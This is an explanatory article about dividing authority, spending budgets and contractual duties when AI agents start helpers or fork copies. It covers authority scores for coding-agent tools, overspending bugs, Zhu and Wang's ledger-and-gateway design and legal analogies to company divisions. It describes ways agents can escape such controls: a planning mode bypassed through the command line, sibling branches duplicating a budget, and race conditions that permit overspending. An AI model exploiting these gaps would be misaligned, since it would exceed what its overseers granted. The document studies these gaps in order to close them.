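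A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two and 0 if it can't contribute. Its authority score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When Codex has to ask the user for approval, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764.

| Tool and setting | Main agent | Helpers |
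|---|---|---|
| Codex, with a user or AI reviewer | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building or planning | 0.896 | 0.896 for every kind |
| Gemini CLI, default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |
| Gemini CLI, few approvals | 0.916 | Generalist 0.916, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |
| Gemini CLI, few approvals but an AI reviewer | 0.468 | Generalist 0.468, Investigator 0.067, CLI Help 0 |

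The scores measure what each participant can do, so they don't fall when the main agent starts more helpers. Ten Codex helpers would each score 0.764. Each would still need approval for the same 279 outcomes but could bring about the other 318 alone. Adding a reviewer, by contrast, roughly halves the scores of Gemini's main agent and Generalist helper in the last row, because neither can bring about most outcomes without the reviewer.

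A helper agent's title is a poor guide to its authority. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through code, but on its own it can bring about all 537 outcomes that the main agent can. OpenCode's planning mode blocks the file-editing tool but not the command line, which an agent can use to edit the same files. Gemini's Investigator has much less authority because it can only read.

The scores give every outcome equal weight, however harmful, and apply only to the versions that Chen and colleagues tested. They also leave out spending limits, which fail differently. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents built with 21 software frameworks overspent. In 11 of the incidents, helpers working in parallel drew on the same budget. If two helpers both read a balance of $10 before either records its spending, each can spend $8, for a total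 of $16. Khan reproduced the fault in a test program, which overspent in all 30 runs. After he added a lock that let only one helper use the balance at a time, the program never overspent. His cases come from public bug reports, so they don't show how common such overspending is.

### Dividing what the parent has left

Checking each new agent separately can miss that together they have more authority than the agent that produced them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two successors. Each successor passes the check because it stays within the old agent's limits, but together they can spend 200 units.

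Zhu and Wang propose a ledger that agents cannot alter and a gateway that checks every protected act, such as a payment, against the ledger before the act takes effect. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $400 of its $1,000 and is about to copy itself.

1. The ledger registers each new branch under exactly one parent and gives it a new identity, even if its files are identical to the parent's.
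2. It subtracts the parent's past spending from the parent's budget, which leaves $600.
3. The request to fork states each branch's share, say $350 for branch A and $250 for branch B. The ledger rejects shares that add up to more than $600, and somebody independent of whoever proposed the branches must approve them.
4. In a single step, the ledger retires the parent and activates both branches, so the parent and its branches never have authority at the same time.
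5. The $400 already spent stays charged to the original grant.
6. The branches cannot later merge their permissions.

After every step, the following holds:

past spending + remaining budgets of all active agents ≤ original grant

Right after the fork, the total is $400 + $350 + $250 = $1,000. If branch A then spends $100, the amounts become $500 + $250 + $250. The operator cannot recover the $100 by restoring A to an earlier state, because the ledger records the restored agent as a new one, with at most the $250 that A had left.

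The ban on merging stops branches from combining permissions in ways nobody approved. One branch might keep permission to read confidential files while the other keeps permission to email outsiders. They may cooperate, but each action has to fall within a single branch's permissions. To enforce this, the gateway has to trace where the contents of an outgoing email came from.

Zhu and Wang prove that the total stays within the original grant however often the agents fork. They also prove that revoking an agent's authority prevents all its descendants from carrying out new protected acts, even descendants that were offline at the time, and that no agent can approve its own successor. The proofs rest on ten assumptions, including that every protected act passes through the gateway, that the ledger records every descendant and that nobody can forge or rewrite its entries. An agent with a card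 number that works at outside shops would break the first of these assumptions, because it could pay without using the gateway.

In tests, a prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 prepared cases, allowing 14 and refusing 18. Zhu and Wang also crashed the program at 16 points during a handover, and each time it recovered to a state with exactly one active agent. For comparison, they simulated a rule that checks each successor separately. It got 29 cases right but let sibling branches copy a budget.

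Because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, the perfect score shows that the prototype follows their rules but not how it would cope with a determined attacker. The proofs assume that the sender of each command has been verified, but the prototype doesn't do this. Zhu and Wang also connected it to two public systems for self-modifying agents, but they used only one modified descendant from each and did not run either system's full evolutionary process.

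### Budgets that only shrink

Many designs for delegation use a simpler rule, that an agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies this rule to spending, access to data and irreversible acts. Each limit can only stay the same or fall when an agent delegates, and the new agent inherits a record of what those above it have already used. Muruaga proves that an agent can therefore never reach more resources than the agent that delegated to it.

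The theorem compares agents along a single chain, so it doesn't limit what siblings can do in total. A coordinator with $1,000 could give ten workers $900 each, or $9,000 in all, without violating the theorem.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires a parent agent's budget to cover its own costs plus the budgets of all its children, and proves that the first agent and all its descendants then stay within the first agent's budget. An agent without children cannot exceed its own budget. Its parent has already set that amount aside, so the parent and its children together cannot exceed the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the first agent.

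An agent and its descendants can also share one account. In *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can obtain, all descendants draw on the first agent's ledger, so starting more workers doesn't let the family obtain more data. But a second family working for the same person has its own ledger, so anyone who can start new families can get around the limit. FactGate requires a person to approve every new worker.

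| Rule for an agent with $1,000 | Limit for each of ten copies | Most they can spend together |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy inherits the permission | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Each copy gets less than the parent, say $900 | $900 | $9,000 |
| The copies divide the budget equally | $100 | $1,000 |
| The copies share one account | $1,000, if the others spend nothing | $1,000 |

Even a simple split of a budget between agents can go wrong in software. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a tool for coordinating agents, subtracted a helper's allowance from its parent agent's budget but accepted negative amounts. An agent with $1,000 could therefore give a helper minus $500 and end up with $1,500. The next version fixed this.

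### What strict division costs

Dividing a budget among copies can leave some with money they don't need and others with too little. If ten copies have $100 each, none can buy a $150 part on its own, although they have $1,000 between them. A shared account avoids this, but every copy must then check it before spending.

Copies cannot all consult their shared account when a network failure separates them. If the budget has room for only one more payment when the connection breaks, neither side can tell whether the other has made it, so they may overspend if both are allowed to spend. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that copies can keep spending safely during such a break only if somebody has divided the budget in advance. Moving money between copies afterwards may require them to coordinate again.

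Recovering money from a branch that has stopped answering is also risky. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers may make one payment each. The second makes its payment. The first sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software assumes the worker has failed and makes its allowance available again. The second worker spends that allowance, and then the first worker's payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments with permission for two. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep the first allowance reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or failed. If no proof ever arrives, nobody can use that money again.

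It can also be hard to know how much to reserve. The price of a call to a language model depends partly on the length of the reply, which nobody knows in advance. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Another method reserves about the right amount but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each purchase, a long delay for an agent that makes many small purchases.

Lending can be more flexible than permanent division. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, a parent lends part of its budget to a helper and gets the loan back when the helper retires. Zhu and Wang's ledger for forks has no such return, because it retires the parent and does not let branches merge. If one branch finishes with $200 left, the other cannot have it. An independent authority could issue a new grant, but only after every active agent in the group had stopped. Zhu and Wang's design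 for delegated budgets does let branches combine what they hold, as long as the ledger can show that no money is counted twice.

Tighter limits on what agents may do also cause some legitimate tasks to fail. In Muruaga's tests, agents' task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points under his rules when a simulated person approved some of the refused actions, and by 13.9 points without those approvals. But the rules blocked every attempt to leak data when he forced a model to make an attacker's request.

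### Three readings of the same copy

Duties are harder to divide than budgets. If an agent owes a customer one delivery and splits the job between two branches of itself, it hasn't met its duty if one branch fails. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows that the technical act of copying doesn't settle who owes what, because institutions can interpret the same copy in at least three ways.

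In their simulation, 16 providers plan routes for eight customers. Each provider's planning software is copied once, and the customers post 64 prepaid tasks that compete for four slots of computing time. Gurney and Morstatter ran the same tasks under three sets of rules:

- **New supplier.** The copy is an independent business. It owns its skill, takes on its own tasks and keeps the payment.
- **Licensed capacity.** The copy adds no business. Its owner licenses the skill to a temporary worker, which has no account and disappears after one task. The worker has the duty to perform the task, but the owner is paid.
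- **Successor.** The copy is a new business that shares its source's standing commitments but not its money. Each task creates one duty for the whole lineage. Whichever member completes it is paid, and the others no longer owe anything.

The routes, results and completion times were identical under all three sets of rules. The first set produced 40 participants: the eight customers, 16 providers and 16 copies. The second produced 24 participants and 64 temporary workers. The third also produced 40 participants, but 16 of them were successors that shared duties with their sources.

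The simulation shows only that software can apply all three sets of rules consistently. Gurney and Morstatter caution that it provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism. Every task succeeded, so it never tested what happens when a lineage fails to perform a shared duty. The providers also began with empty accounts, so a successor had no savings to miss out on.

### A delivery, a fork and a failure

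An example of a failed delivery shows the differences. Suppose an agent that runs a printing business owes a customer 500 brochures by Friday, and the customer will pay $2,000 on delivery. On Wednesday the agent copies itself. Branch A, the original, continues the business and keeps its account, while branch B is the copy. A ruins the print run on Thursday, but B could still finish the job.

| Reading | Who owes the brochures | Who is paid if B delivers them | Who answers if nobody does |
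|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | A | B, under a new contract | A |
| Licensed capacity | A | A, because B has no account | A |
| Successor | A and B | B | A and B |

If B is a new supplier, it can refuse to help or charge a higher price because the customer needs the brochures urgently. A would then owe the customer the extra cost. The customer does best if B is treated as A's successor, because B then already has a duty to deliver at the agreed price.

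In the simulation, the temporary worker has the duty to perform. The licensed reading needs to change that one rule, which would leave the customer for the brochures with a claim against a process that has no money and may no longer exist. The table therefore keeps the duty with A, which made the promise and collects the payment.

If B fails instead, A owes the brochures under every reading. A can seek compensation from B if B is an independent supplier that A hired, but A bears the loss if B is only licensed capacity. Under the successor reading, A can deliver and keep the whole payment, even if B has done half the work. A fair version of the rule would need to divide the payment between them.

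The new supplier reading is also open to abuse. An operator could fork an agent that was about to miss its deadline, move its customers and all its money to B, and leave the debt with A. If the missed delivery costs the customer $3,000, the customer collects nothing from A. If each branch is liable for half, the customer collects $1,500 from B. The customer recovers the full $3,000 only if each branch is liable for the whole amount, and it can't collect that amount twice.

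Budgets and debts therefore need different rules. Dividing a budget among branches protects the people who would bear the losses, but dividing a debt can hurt creditors, because some branches may be unable to pay their share. Branches that share a debt still need to divide the work, or both may print the brochures and only one will be paid. A ledger like the one Zhu and Wang propose could permit only one branch to place the print order, while both remained liable to the customer.

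Under current law, the customer would usually seek a remedy from the person or company behind the agent, whichever branch failed. The readings matter more on a marketplace where agents have their own accounts, or if lawmakers create legal entities for them. For example, if both branches worked inside one A-corp, the company would owe the customer the brochures before and after the fork.

### How companies divide their debts

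Companies can also split, and the law has had to decide what happens to their creditors. When two US companies merge under Delaware law, the surviving company takes on the debts of both. A split is harder to deal with because several companies may survive, and the owners have a reason to put the debts in the weakest one.

Texas lets a company divide itself under a plan that assigns its assets and debts to different successors. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used this law to move its liability for claims that its talc products caused cancer into a new company, which soon filed for bankruptcy. A US appeals court ordered the bankruptcy dismissed in 2023 because the new company was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund it, so the money to pay claimants was not limited to the assets it received in the division.

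European rules give creditors more protection. In a division, if the company that receives a debt fails to pay it, the others that received assets are generally liable too. EU law allows member states to limit each of these other companies' liability to the net assets it received. In Germany, the companies involved normally remain jointly liable for five years for debts from before the division.

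The successor reading resembles the European approach, but Gurney and Morstatter found no existing institution that matched it as a whole. Dividing a company also takes long enough for creditors to object, whereas an agent can fork before the customer knows about it. The customer would need a record of the fork to find the other branch. The register that Blycha and colleagues propose could supply that record.

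Making every branch liable for all of the original agent's debts could discourage even honest businesses from forking. If an agent with $50,000 of debts made 100 branches, a supplier dealing with any one of them would have to worry that the branch might have to pay the whole $50,000. A limit like the one in EU law would reduce this problem. If branch B received $800 in the fork, it would be liable for at most $800 of the older debts. Creditors could still claim against all the assets the agent had before it forked, and a supplier to B would know that B could lose no more than $800 to those debts.
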